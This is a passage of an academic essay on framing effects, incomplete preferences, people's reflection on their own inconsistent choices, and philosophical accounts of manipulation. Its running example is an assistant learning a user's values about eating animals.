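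These experiments don't show that such inferences cause framing effects. In 2017, Leong and colleagues tested whether they do, using the basketball player example. One group rated his value to a team and gave higher ratings when he "made 40%" than when he "missed 60%". A second group read one of the two wordings and estimated how well a typical player shoots. Those who read "made" tended to give lower estimates. Each person in a third group then saw the player's full record, with both percentages, next to an estimate from somebody in the second group. They rated the player more highly if the estimate came from someone who had read "made". The third group had never seen a one-sided description, so the inference was enough to reproduce the effect without the wording.

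In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller effect. Presumably they already knew what a typical player manages and didn't need to guess. A medical example affected them as much as everyone else, so they weren't immune to framing in general.

In all these framing experiments, the researchers assigned the wordings at random, so participants were mistaken to infer anything from them. McKenzie and colleagues compare this to an optical illusion in which two identical tabletops, drawn at different angles, seem to have different shapes. We misjudge the shapes because we rely on cues that work well with real tables. Inferring meaning from other people's choice of words is likewise a useful habit, even if an experimenter can exploit it.

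So far, information leakage doesn't explain the disease problem. Each version describes both programs in the same frame, either as lives saved or as deaths. To justify the usual answers, mentioning lives saved would have to reveal something that favors the sure program over the gamble, and McKenzie and colleagues say nobody has established this.

It could easily explain Mara's answers, though. If an assistant that has always asked about "animal welfare" suddenly asks about "meals that made an animal suffer", she may suspect that it has learned something about her meals. Her 7 would then be a reasonable response to the change in wording, even if a designer made the change only for clarity and didn't mean to signal anything.

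### When no option is best

The other assumption is that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. *Incomplete preferences* leave some pairs of options unranked. Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, give the example of a mug that someone values at between $5 and $10. If her preferences were complete, she would switch from wanting the mug to wanting the money at an exact price, down to the fraction of a cent. Rationality does not seem to require such precision.

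McKenzie and colleagues describe a person who scores options on two attributes and gives the first between two and three times as much weight as the second. In Mara's case, the first score might be for sparing animals and the second for taste. If the weight is *w*, a meal with scores (*x*, *y*) is worth *wx* + *y*. Compare a lentil dish at (5, 5) with a fish dish at (4, 6):

$$(5w+5)-(4w+6) = w-1$$

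This is between 1 and 2, so the lentils are better at every weight she might use. Now suppose the fish tastes better and scores (4, 7.5):

$$(5w+5)-(4w+7.5) = w-2.5$$

This ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so the lentils score higher at some weights and the fish at others. Mara's values don't determine which of those weights to use, so the two meals are unranked.

That is different from indifference. If she were indifferent, any small improvement to one meal would make her prefer it. But if the fish's taste score rises from 7.5 to 7.6, the difference runs from −0.6 to 0.4, and the meals are still unranked, as they are for every score between 7 and 8.

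If Mara picks the lentils under one wording and the fish under another, her choice depends on the frame, but she hasn't chosen a worse meal either time. The argument from the disease problem fails here because it requires one option to be better. She would still be making an error if some wording led her to choose the fish at (4, 6).

Repeated choices need more care. Suppose Mara swaps the lentils at (5, 5) for the fish at (4, 7.5), which is unranked against them. She then swaps the fish for a second lentil dish at (4.9, 5). These two are also unranked, since 0.9*w* − 2.5 runs from −0.7 to 0.2. Each swap was permissible, but she ends up with a meal that is worse than the first on one score and equal on the other. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that people can protect themselves by sticking to their earlier arbitrary choices when a related choice comes up. An assistant could do the same for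 Mara by keeping a record of her choices.

Options can be unranked because weights are imprecise, but also because values conflict. Sher and McKenzie use the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student torn between leaving the country to fight the Nazis and staying at home to support his mother. He ranks leaving higher as a citizen but staying higher as a son. He accepts both ways of evaluating the choice but has no principle for reconciling them.

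Perhaps the disease problem involves a similar conflict. Someone could want to be certain that at least some people survive, and also want everyone to have a chance, without having decided which matters more. The two wordings might then bring different goals to mind. But the framing effect is poor evidence for this, because people with settled preferences who were confused by the wording could give the same answers. Incompleteness would mean that we can't conclude people chose badly, but it wouldn't explain why mentioning deaths pushes them toward the gamble rather than away from it.

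### Agamemnon's two descriptions

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez (2022) goes further in *Rational framing effects*, arguing that a person can rationally value one thing differently under two descriptions while knowing that they describe the same thing. Neither better information nor a clearer question would remove the difference.

His main example is Agamemnon, the leader of the Greek fleet in Aeschylus's play. The fleet can't sail to Troy without wind, and a prophet tells him that the goddess Artemis will send it only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. According to Bermúdez, Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

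If *o* is that act, *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the two frames, and *A* is the alternative, then his preferences are

$$F_1(o) \succ A \succ F_2(o)$$

Bermúdez calls such preferences *quasi-cyclical*. In an ordinary cycle, a person prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*, so whatever she picks, she prefers something else. He says Agamemnon's preferences don't form a cycle because people have preferences over framed outcomes rather than bare ones. People hold preferences for reasons, and some reasons have force only within a frame. An Agamemnon who saw only the goddess's command would be consistent, but he would have missed something important about what he was about to do.

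According to Ivanković's (2022) review of Bermúdez's earlier book on framing effects, Bermúdez thinks people are irrational if they keep their different answers to the disease problem after someone has pointed out that the wordings are equivalent. But he defends framing effects in complicated decisions where several values conflict, including some everyday ones. For example, someone may prefer another drink to a clear head in the morning, yet prefer having resisted the drink to having it. She knows that resisting the drink is also what gives her the clear head, and thinking of the outcome as having resisted can help her go home.

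Mara could be in a similar position. She might prefer her grandmother's trout recipe to lentils, and lentils to an animal that suffocated, even though she knows that the trout suffocated.

One reply is that a rational person has to combine the frames into a single verdict. Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, points out that someone who prefers coffee to tea may still choose tea over an overpriced, watery coffee. That preference holds only when other things are equal. Agamemnon's two preferences could be of this kind. Both would then be real, but neither would settle what he should do. Once he considers everything, he has one ranking, and it doesn't matter what he calls the sacrifice. Lau treats the drinker in the same way. If resisting is valuable, the drinker undervalued the clear head by leaving out the value of resisting. Weisel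 and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, similarly argue that Bermúdez confuses preferences between whole outcomes with preferences between aspects of them, and that ordinary trade-offs can explain the choices.

Bermúdez answers that people can't always combine their reasons in this way, because some reasons lose their force when a person steps back from the frame. Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, thinks this proves less than Bermúdez needs. A reason with no force outside its frame may not affect the person's overall preference, which needn't vary with the frame. Dohrn also holds that someone who deliberately and voluntarily does one thing doesn't prefer to do the other. Agamemnon must either sacrifice Iphigenia or spare her. Whichever he deliberately does, we can call his opposing attitude a wish or a desire, and it's unclear what calling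 it a preference adds. Bermúdez takes later regret as a sign that the opposing preference was there all along, but an unfulfilled wish would explain the regret just as well.

Ivanković also wonders whether these are preferences or only considerations. If Agamemnon acted on them, he might trade back and forth between the same options and lose a little each time, as people with cyclical preferences can.

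The other main reply is that the object of choice has changed. Lau considers projects that succeed only if people approach them in a certain frame of mind, such as believing that they can improve with practice. It may be rational to take on such a project in one frame of mind and not in another. But then the person is choosing between the project with that frame of mind and the project without it. Those are different options, so the person can evaluate them differently without violating description invariance. This reply works well when a frame changes what happens, but less well for Agamemnon, since Iphigenia dies in either case. And if we counted every new description as a new option, nobody could violate description invariance.

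A less drastic way to save Bermúdez's example is to treat Agamemnon like Sartre's student. Sher and McKenzie suggest that each frame has its own ranking and that Agamemnon has no principle for combining them, which would make his overall preferences incomplete rather than quasi-cyclical. Pettigrew (2022), in *Competing reasons, incomplete preferences, and framing effects*, also rejects the quasi-cyclical description and offers two replacements. As Dohrn describes them, Agamemnon's ranking of what is better would put neither option ahead, while his dispositions to act would shift from one ordinary ranking to another.

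Much of this disagreement is about what to call a preference. For a value learner, Dohrn's usage seems more practical, because the assistant has to order either the trout or the lentils and can't order a framed outcome. But Bermúdez is right that a single description can hide a reason. If the assistant asks Mara only about her grandmother's recipe, it may never learn that she minds how the fish died. It should ask under both descriptions to find out what she cares about, even if it can act on only one verdict.

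### What to do with a 4 and a 7

The assistant's easiest option is to average Mara's two answers and use 5.5, but whether that makes sense depends on why the answers differ.

Suppose both questions mean the same to her, she has a settled weight, and the wording is distorting her answers. Averaging then works if the two wordings shift her answers by equal amounts in opposite directions. But if her real answer is 4 and only the second wording distorts it, adding three points, the average is 1.5 points too high, however many times the assistant asks. More wordings help only if their distortions cancel out, and the designer can't check that without some independent idea of the right answer.

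If Mara is drawing an inference, each number may be a sensible response to what she believes when she gives it. Averaging them can then produce a figure that no state of information would justify. In the research team example, the plain average of 62% and 29% is about 45%, although a listener who had heard neither description should say 50%. Weighting the two answers by how often speakers use each description (65% and 35% of the time) gives 50%, but discards whatever the speaker's choice of description revealed. It would be better to tell Mara what she is trying to guess, such as how her usual meals compare with other people's, and ask again. If her answers move closer together, as the basketball experts' ratings did, the gap probably came from the inference.

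If she simply took the two phrases to mean different things, the assistant has two answers to two questions and should keep both.

When Mara has no settled weight, an average gives a false impression of precision. In the example with the lentils and the fish, the middle of her range is *w* = 2.5, which makes (5, 5) and (4, 7.5) exactly equal. An assistant that used this figure would order the fish as soon as its taste score rose to 7.6, although her values don't favor it. It could instead keep the whole range, rule out any meal that is worse than some other available meal at every weight in it, and let her choose among the rest. The range itself would be uncertain, since two wordings may not reveal its full extent. Because the wording can affect her choice between unranked meals, anyone who writes the questions has some power to steer her.

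Different methods of asking, like different wordings, can produce conflicting answers. McKenzie and colleagues mention experiments in which people choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. They also note that people may take a default option as a recommendation. An assistant that learns from Mara's ratings one week and her choices the next should therefore expect some disagreement between the two, even if her values stay the same.

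A distorted answer and an unsettled value are the hardest to tell apart. Making one meal slightly better would reveal whether Mara was exactly indifferent, but a small improvement could leave a strong distortion in place, just as it leaves an unranked pair unranked. McKenzie and colleagues argue that consistency tests can't help much here. If we already know enough about someone's interests to say that a choice was bad, we don't need the test, and if we don't know enough, the test won't show whether it was. The assistant can still show Mara both questions side by side and ask whether she wants to keep both answers.

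## The reflection test: letting people judge their own inconsistencies

Suppose the assistant shows Mara both questions on one screen, reminds her that she answered 4 to one and 7 to the other, and asks whether she wants to keep both answers. She might say that the questions mean the same thing and pick one number, or that they are about different things and keep both. Either way, the designer doesn't have to decide which wordings are equivalent.

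Kahneman and Tversky came to adopt this approach partly because other researchers kept disputing whether the two versions of the disease problem were the same. Kahneman wrote in 2000, in a passage that McKenzie and colleagues quote, that the decision maker should consider both versions and determine whether the differences are "sufficiently consequential to justify different choices". Under this *reflection test*, someone who decides that the difference doesn't matter, but has answered the two versions differently, is inconsistent by her own standard.

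The statistician Leonard Savage had described a similar experience in 1954: "In reversing my preference … I have corrected an error." He granted that preferences are subjective and so in one sense can't be wrong, but he thought they could be wrong in a subtler sense. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, offer a definition of that subtler sense. They count a choice as a mistake if it breaks a rule and the person would not stand by the choice after understanding the rule and what it implies.

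The reflection test is attractive for value learning because Mara would define the relation ~ herself, one pair of questions at a time. Whether it works depends on what people do when they see their answers together.

### Do people regret their framing effects?

In 1984, Kahneman and Tversky reported that people who saw their conflicting answers to the disease problem were typically puzzled. These people still felt drawn to both answers but also wanted to be consistent. McKenzie and colleagues point out that Kahneman and Tversky gave no figures for how many people felt this way.

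Frisch (1993) found that, among participants who had shown the framing effect on the disease problem, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said afterwards that the two versions should be treated the same. The rest did not think they had made an error.

McKenzie and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, a doctor can tell a patient that a treatment cures 80% of people or that 20% remain sick. Participants saw the treatment's results in a pie chart and judged whether it would be a mistake for the patient to let the doctor's wording influence her. Just over half thought that letting it influence her would be in her interest. Beforehand, participants had read an argument that the wording is irrelevant, an argument that it reveals the doctor's opinion, both, or neither, but this made no significant difference to their judgments.

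In the second experiment, participants rated how fatty or lean some ground beef was, compared with other beef on the market, first under one description ("85% lean" or "15% fat") and then under the other. Their two ratings differed in 45% of cases. The researchers then showed everyone both descriptions together, explained that only the wording differed, and let them change their ratings. Only 15% of all participants did, so at least two-thirds of those who had given different ratings kept them. On a scale of reasonableness with a midpoint of 6, people who had given different ratings rated doing so at 6.4, while people who had answered consistently rated it at 3.3. After everyone had read arguments on both sides, only 2% changed their ratings of the beef.

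Ground beef is a favorable case for the framing effect, because the wording can reveal how the meat compares with other meat. But the third experiment used a version of the disease problem, where nobody has shown that the wording reveals anything useful, and the results were similar. On a scale from −3 to 3, people who had shown the effect rated answering differently at 1.3, and the others rated it at 0.1. Arguments again had almost no influence. (These figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a fairly difficult comprehension question.)

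This is good evidence against the claim that people generally wish they could avoid framing effects, but weaker evidence that the effects are reasonable. People who have just given two different answers have a motive to defend them, so the ratings may partly result from the framing effect. A mean of 1.3 is also consistent with a sizable minority thinking they had made a mistake.

The arguments were included because Slovic and Tversky proposed in 1974 that people should accept a truly rational principle more as they understand it better, an idea they credited in spirit to Savage. But as McKenzie and colleagues note, researchers who understand these principles very well still disagree about them.

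### Choosing the rules first

A researcher who points out an inconsistency may seem to be asking the participant to remove it. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to avoid this problem by having people choose their own rules before making any choices that could break them.

The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, saw rules for choosing between lotteries, which were shown as colored circles with their prizes and probabilities hidden. For each rule, participants decided whether to have the computer apply it for them or to choose for themselves, and this decision could affect their earnings. For example, if someone selected transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C, the computer would give her A rather than C.

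The researchers also included the opposite of each rule, such as one that would give the same person C. Nobody has a good reason to want these *control rules*, so they show how readily people accept any rule an experimenter offers. Participants selected the standard rules about 85% of the time and the control rules about 10%.

They then chose between lotteries that earlier studies had found likely to produce violations. People who had selected a rule they wanted to follow broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't selected it, a difference that could be due to chance.

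Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing, and the researchers recommended none of these options. Across 468 conflicts with the standard rules, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict in place in 37%. The remaining 3% fit none of these categories.

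The control rules are a useful check on the 47%. People who had selected a control rule and then broken it changed their choices to fit it 20% of the time, even though the rule was absurd. Suppose that a fifth of people would bring their choices into line with any rule they had accepted, and that a share *m* of the others do so because the rule appeals to them. Then

$$0.47 = 0.20 + 0.80m, \qquad m \approx 0.34$$

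This is only a rough correction, since the few people who select an absurd rule may be unusual. But participants who had selected both a rule and its opposite behaved similarly. They changed their choices 40% of the time for the standard rule and 19% of the time for the control.

The conflicts that people left in place are harder to interpret, because some participants may have left them out of tiredness. In a version where it cost $1 to turn down a rule, people faced more conflicts, and the share they left alone rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last.

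### The effect depends on the rule

The overall figure of 47% combines very different results for the six rules. The table gives the share of conflicts in which participants changed their choices to fit the rule, with the number of conflicts in brackets.

| Rule | What it requires | Standard rule | Its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Choose the same way whenever the same pair comes up | 79% (52) | 43% (7) |
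| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Don't reverse a choice between two options because a third is available | 78% (63) | 14% (42) |
| Transitivity | If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 66% (41) | 0% (22) |
| Branch independence | If two gambles share a part, swapping that part for another in both changes nothing | 55% (22) | 25% (8) |
| Independence | Mixing both options with the same third lottery changes nothing | 34% (96) | 24% (29) |
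| Stochastic dominance | Take the gamble with the better chance of exceeding any given amount | 29% (194) | 44% (16) |

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed these data in *Reconsidering mistakes*. The original tests had treated repeated decisions by one person as if they came from different people, and had given more weight to people who broke many rules. After correcting both problems, Bayle and colleagues found that people favored the standard rule over its opposite only for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The lack of a clear preference for consistency is weak evidence, because hardly anyone had selected the opposite rule. The lack of one for independence matches Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online study of 500 people, who changed their choices in 31% of conflicts whether the rule was independence or its opposite.

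Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online study with 451 people that tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives. People who had broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the control. The effect is real but much smaller than in the laboratory data, where the figures were 71% and 17%. The online participants may have been paying less attention, since 51% of them selected the absurd control rule.

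Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for violations that people don't correct. People may reject the rule, or they may not see that they have broken it, which is more likely when the rule involves combining probabilities. A value learner should treat these cases differently. If Mara rejects independence, the assistant should respect the pattern in her choices, but if she has made a calculation error, it should help her fix it.

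Results on stochastic dominance suggest that people do overlook errors. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, 90% of participants selected it, more than any other rule, and 85% of those people then broke it at least once. The rule only requires taking the better chance of more money, so it's hard to believe that most of them objected to it. The same doubt applies to Birnbaum and Bahra's students, who reliably preferred the worse urn. If they had seen the rule beside their choice, many might still have kept the worse urn, but this wouldn't show that they wanted it.

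Independence is more contentious. Suppose someone prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second choice is the first preceded by a 75% chance of winning nothing (0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20), so independence requires the same preference both times. Savage would have corrected one of these preferences, but other people may think that certainty is worth a lower expected payoff and that the two situations differ.

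Humphrey and Kruse tested a version of this principle in 2024 and 2025 by giving people arguments about their choices. Slovic and Tversky had done the same with 29 people and hypothetical gambles, but Humphrey and Kruse used larger samples and real money. According to Bayle and colleagues, violations persisted after people had read Savage's reasoning. But Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) report in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that the systematic violation appeared only after people had read the arguments. Explaining both sides may have given some people a new reason to break the principle.

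### Who counts as having made a mistake

In a 2026 version of that paper, Herweg and colleagues got nearly the opposite result to Nielsen and Rehbeck. They left out the control rules, which might have made the standard ones look better by comparison. They also showed people all their choices relating to a rule at once, whether or not they had broken it, and displayed the lotteries so people could see what each would pay on the same random draw.

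This display can give people a reason to break a rule. In one pair, both lotteries pay €30 with probability 20%. The first pays €9 with probability 42% and the second pays €9 with probability 38%. Otherwise, they pay nothing. The first is clearly better, but on a fifth of the draws it pays nothing while the second pays €30. Someone who dreads the regret of missing out on that €30 might choose the second.

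Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up selecting the rule and following it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fit one of these descriptions were intentional.

Much of the disagreement comes from which people the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied only people who had selected a rule before breaking it, so they left out anyone who had objected to the rule from the start. When Herweg and colleagues excluded these people too, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule. For transitivity, it fell from 73% to 43%.

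Neither way of counting is neutral. The first excludes some of the people most likely to reject a rule on principle. The second counts people as intentional violators if they never selected the rule and then changed nothing. This group could include people who didn't understand the rule, had lost interest, or agreed with the rule but preferred to make their own choices. In about seven out of ten cases counted as intentional, the person's final decision about the rule was the same as their first.

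A further 112 people saw the lotteries in a plainer format that listed each lottery's prizes in order. None of them violated stochastic dominance, compared with about half of the people who saw the other formats. The plainer format made the better lottery easy to spot, but it also removed the information about regret, so the comparison doesn't show whether people in the other formats violated dominance by oversight or for a reason.

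### Reconsidering retirement plans

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 students to make hypothetical investment choices for retirement, presenting the same choice in several ways. A plan might appear as a gamble at age 35 followed by another at 50, or as a single gamble with the probabilities already multiplied out. The researchers never told students the rules for consistent choice. When a student's answers conflicted, they showed both and asked whether the situations were different enough for different choices to make sense.

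Of these students, 237 came back a few weeks later and repeated the whole procedure. At the start of the first session, they made 22.4% of the inconsistent choices they could have made, and by the end of the second, 8.4%. Cyclical preferences fell from 38.1% of the possible cases to 5.3%.

One kind of inconsistency hardly changed, at 13.9% before reflection and 14.2% after. Students chose differently at age 50 depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment. Some may really have cared about what they had given up. The researchers tested one plausible explanation of this kind, which predicted that giving up the safe option would make people bolder, but about as many became more cautious.

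People could have removed inconsistencies without getting closer to what they wanted, for instance by always keeping the answer on the left. If they had, their revised choices in the two sessions would have agreed no more often than their original ones. Agreement rose from 68.1% to 72.2%, which suggests that reflection brought people slightly closer to a lasting preference, but that most of the improvement in consistency had other causes.

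### Seeing both versions changes the question

The students also explained their revisions. In 45.7% of cases they said they had made a mistake the first time, but in 38.4% they chose "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." Benjamin and colleagues count both as accepting the rule. The second explanation is a problem for a value learner, because the earlier answer may have been accurate when the person gave it.

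As Fisher observed, seeing two descriptions together can also change how someone reads them. If Mara gave a 7 because she inferred from the new wording that something else had changed, she may go back to 4 when she learns that nothing else has. Her 4 is then the better guide, but the assistant would be wrong to conclude that she is easily swayed by words.

People may also defer to whoever is asking. Benjamin and colleagues checked for this by asking students to reconsider choices that were already consistent. Students changed these only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46.0% when the choices conflicted, which rules out that people change their answers whenever they are asked to reconsider. But students with conflicting answers were told on screen that they had chosen one option in one question and the other option in another, which could easily sound like a criticism. Students with consistent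 answers had nothing to feel embarrassed about, so the check can't show how much of the 46.0% was deference.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study gives another reason for caution. People who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped the rule (36% and 17%). Those who scored above average changed their choices and dropped the rule about equally often (27% and 30%). Perhaps the rule helped people who found the lotteries confusing, or perhaps people who are less sure of themselves defer more readily. Mara might defer more to an assistant she relies on every day than to a stranger in a laboratory, and the assistant would also choose which of her inconsistencies to show her.

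### Showing Mara both answers

The assistant can reduce some of these problems by including pairs of answers that already agree, offering "keep both" as prominently as the other options, and asking again a week later with the questions in a different order. It could also occasionally suggest a poor reason for changing an answer to see whether she accepts it, although users might reasonably object.

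If Mara then says that both questions ask the same thing, picks 4 and still picks 4 a week later, the assistant has fairly good evidence that the second wording was distorting her answer. This evidence is strongest when the comparison is easy, as it is here. If she is inconsistent in how she trades off small risks over a year of meals, the assistant should first work through the consequences with her. Otherwise she may keep an error she can't see.

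If she keeps both answers because the questions mean different things to her, the assistant has learned how she interprets the questions. It still has to work out how each answer applies to her meals.

Mara might also agree that her answers should match but be unable to choose between them. When students in Benjamin and colleagues' study declined to rank options that formed a cycle, they said they didn't know what they preferred in 45.6% of cases and that the options were equally good in only 15.0%. If Mara doesn't know, she may have an answer she hasn't found yet, or her values may not settle the question. More time might help in the first case. In the second, she would give a number if pressed, but it wouldn't reflect her values.

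The reflection test also needs an inconsistency. If every wording pushes Mara's answers up by three points, they will agree with one another and the assistant will have nothing to show her. If her answers conflict because her views have changed, she will judge the conflict from her present point of view. When the assistant shows her last month's 4 beside today's 7, she will probably say that the 7 is right, whether she changed her mind because she read the evidence about fish and pain or because the campaign's videos worked.

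## Manipulation: influence that does not work by good reasons

Mara's videos show real fish, and she watches them by choice. If she ends up at 7, the campaign can claim it gave her facts and let her make up her own mind. Whether that defense works depends on what separates manipulation from persuasion. Philosophers have proposed several definitions, and each gets some fairly clear case wrong.

### Bypassing reason

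On one view, a manipulator bypasses the target's reasoning. The best example is subliminal advertising as people usually imagine it. A message to drink Coke flashes past too quickly to notice, and the viewer buys a Coke without thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that subliminal advertising probably doesn't work like this, but would clearly be manipulation if it did.

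Most manipulators have no such power and need their targets to think. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a presidential candidate who needs the votes of religious conservatives and quotes scripture at his public appearances, although he is very skeptical about God and scripture. If this wins him votes, he has plausibly manipulated the voters. But his plan works only because they reason, since they have to notice the quotations, infer that he is like them and treat that as a reason to vote for him.

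Gorin argues that a manipulator need not subvert someone's reasoning by giving it a false premise. For example, suppose someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months, and until then he gives you sound arguments and sensible advice so that you will trust him. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. If you later read his journal, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you, even though his arguments were sound and you were right to accept them.

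On a weaker version of the view, manipulation is hidden influence, which the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. This covers many framing effects, and Mara's videos if she doesn't know that the campaign picked them to exploit her guilt, but not nagging or guilt trips, which are hard to miss. Another version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, which includes too much. Few of us would call people manipulators for dressing up for a job interview, even though they hope to make an impression and one day's clothes are poor evidence of what they are like the rest of the year.

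### Trickery

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain norms. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. The norms that count are those the influencer accepts for the target.

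Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, fits this definition well. He convinces Othello that his faithful wife is having an affair, mostly through hints and details that he knows prove nothing. Othello ends up with a false belief, unjustified jealousy and a fixation on a misplaced handkerchief.

The definition also explains why an appeal to emotion can be innocent. Someone who vividly describes starving children because he thinks his listener gives their suffering too little weight is trying to move the listener toward the right attitude. Likewise, the campaigners aren't manipulating Mara if they believe she should feel guilty about fish, but the same videos are manipulation if they think her guilt is excessive and only want her donations.

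Noggle judges manipulation by the influencer's norms partly because lying is judged the same way. A liar asserts what he believes to be false, and his assertion is a lie even if it happens to be true. Noggle also thinks that a rule against manipulation is useful only if people can tell when they are breaking it.

However, some manipulators don't want their targets to fall short of anything. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk gives the example of a school cafeteria manager who arranges the food so that students will take the healthy options. The manager wants them to eat well and doesn't want to give them a faulty belief or desire. In another example, a politician who cares nothing about the environment wins office with good arguments for protecting it. Her voters believe something true for good reasons. Klenk considers both cases manipulation, and the trickery account has trouble explaining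 why.

### Pressure

Suppose a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that she needs it, but she takes it to stay on good terms with him. Refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. Faden, Beauchamp and King used this example in 1986 to place manipulation between persuasion and coercion. On the pressure account, someone manipulates by attaching a penalty to refusal, but not one so severe that the target has no reasonable alternative. Nagging, sulking and emotional blackmail all work this way.

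Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him, so not all manipulation is pressure, and most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more recent proposal by Noggle, that pressure and trickery both make the target commit a mistake. The mistake in trickery is a faulty state of mind, while under pressure it is weakness of will, or doing what one judges to be the worse option. But the patient might correctly judge that her doctor's goodwill is worth a pill, and then it's hard to find her mistake.

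Pressure is a problem for a value learner because it can change what people do without changing what they value. If Mara's flatmate sulks whenever she cooks trout, she may stop buying it and still care about animal suffering as much as before. An assistant that learned from her shopping would wrongly infer that her values had changed.

### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk argues that manipulators all choose a means of influence because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person recognize the reasons she has and act on them. A persuader, by contrast, wants people to change their minds because they see the reasons, and would choose another method if this one didn't reveal any. Pictures and displays of emotion can reveal reasons too, not only arguments.

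This explains the doctor, the cafeteria manager, the candidate who quotes scripture and the insincere environmentalist. It also covers people who manipulate without meaning to, such as someone who sulks out of habit. On this account, Mara's campaign is manipulating her if it would still have sent the videos had they revealed nothing relevant but worked just as well, whatever the campaign believes about fish.

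One difficulty for Klenk's account is the job applicant, who also chooses clothes for their effect. Klenk could accept that this is manipulation, because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong (he allows that lovers and the parents of young children may do it legitimately). But then the label would no longer pick out the changes a value learner should resist. The account also misses some changes a learner should worry about. A conspiracy theorist may take great care to show people the reasons as he sees them, so he isn't careless in Klenk's sense, but he can still leave them believing nonsense.

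### Misleading someone with true statements

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes a discussion about abortion between Anna and Bob. Anna is strongly pro-choice and knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her position. She thinks these facts would mislead him, so she leaves them out. The facts she does give him are accurate, and she sincerely believes her conclusion. Breakey calls this *rational manipulation*, provided that Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to withhold information. The trickery account would presumably not count it as manipulation, because Anna is trying to lead Bob toward what she takes to be the truth.

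Selection of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose there are ten independent findings about whether fish suffer, and each one should either double or halve the odds that Mara gives to the claim that they do. Six support the claim and four count against it. If she starts at even odds, her odds after seeing all ten, only the six, or only the four should be

$$2^{6}\cdot 2^{-4} = 4, \qquad 2^{6} = 64, \qquad 2^{-4} = \tfrac{1}{16}$$

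These correspond to probabilities of 80%, 98% and 6%. Two rival campaigns could therefore leave her almost certain of opposite conclusions without telling her anything false, and a fact-checker who reviewed each video separately would find no errors. If Mara knew that there were ten findings and that the first campaign showed all the favorable ones, she could infer that the other four were unfavorable and arrive at 80%. This is why Bob's expectations matter. Jurors can allow for missing evidence because they know the rules exclude some, but Bob thinks he is hearing the whole case.

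### The influencer's aims and the recipient's state

The trickery and carelessness accounts both define manipulation by something about the influencer. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, criticizes Noggle's version for relying on the influencer's own belief about what is ideal for the other person. He imagines a racist school principal who talks down to a student to make her afraid and keep her from thinking clearly. The principal sincerely believes that this is the right state for her, so on Noggle's account he isn't manipulating her. The more self-serving an influencer's idea of other people's good is, the less of his behavior counts as manipulation on this account. Werner's most extreme character, Egon, believes that other people are in their ideal state when they serve Egon, so he can deceive people and play on their emotions all day without manipulating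 anyone.

The account can also classify good behavior as manipulation. Suppose the principal, out of professional habit, is for once helpful and respectful to the student. He thinks this is bad for her, so he is manipulating her on Werner's reading of the account.

Klenk's version handles the principal's bullying better, since the principal presumably doesn't care whether his tone of voice reveals any reasons. But it still depends only on the influencer.

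The alternative test is whether the influence moved the recipient's attitudes away from the standards that apply to them. If those are her own standards, the influencer may not know them, and so may not know whether he is manipulating her. Werner adds that this test overlooks people whose own standards are faulty, such as someone with an irrational tendency to feel guilty. Mara may be such a person, since the videos make her feel terrible and she may agree that she deserves to. Objective standards would avoid this problem, but there may be no objective fact about how guilty she should feel about a trout.

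*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covers nine studies with 10,101 participants, counts the manipulative cues in a model's messages and separately measures the messages' effect on readers. The number of cues might not predict the effect, since a message without any might still mislead.

### What a value learner needs to know

The assistant has to decide whether Mara's 7 is good evidence of the value target. This is different from deciding whether the campaign deserves blame, which would require knowing the campaign's aims.

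Suppose the same videos reach Mara in the same order, but nobody chose them to exploit her guilt. Perhaps a recommendation algorithm tested thousands of clips and kept the ones that held the attention of viewers like her, or a server fault removed all the episodes with contrary evidence from a balanced series. She watches the videos in the same mood and reaches 7 by the same steps. If her 7 is poor evidence when the campaign is responsible, it is equally poor evidence here. A test that requires a manipulator's intention would miss both cases.

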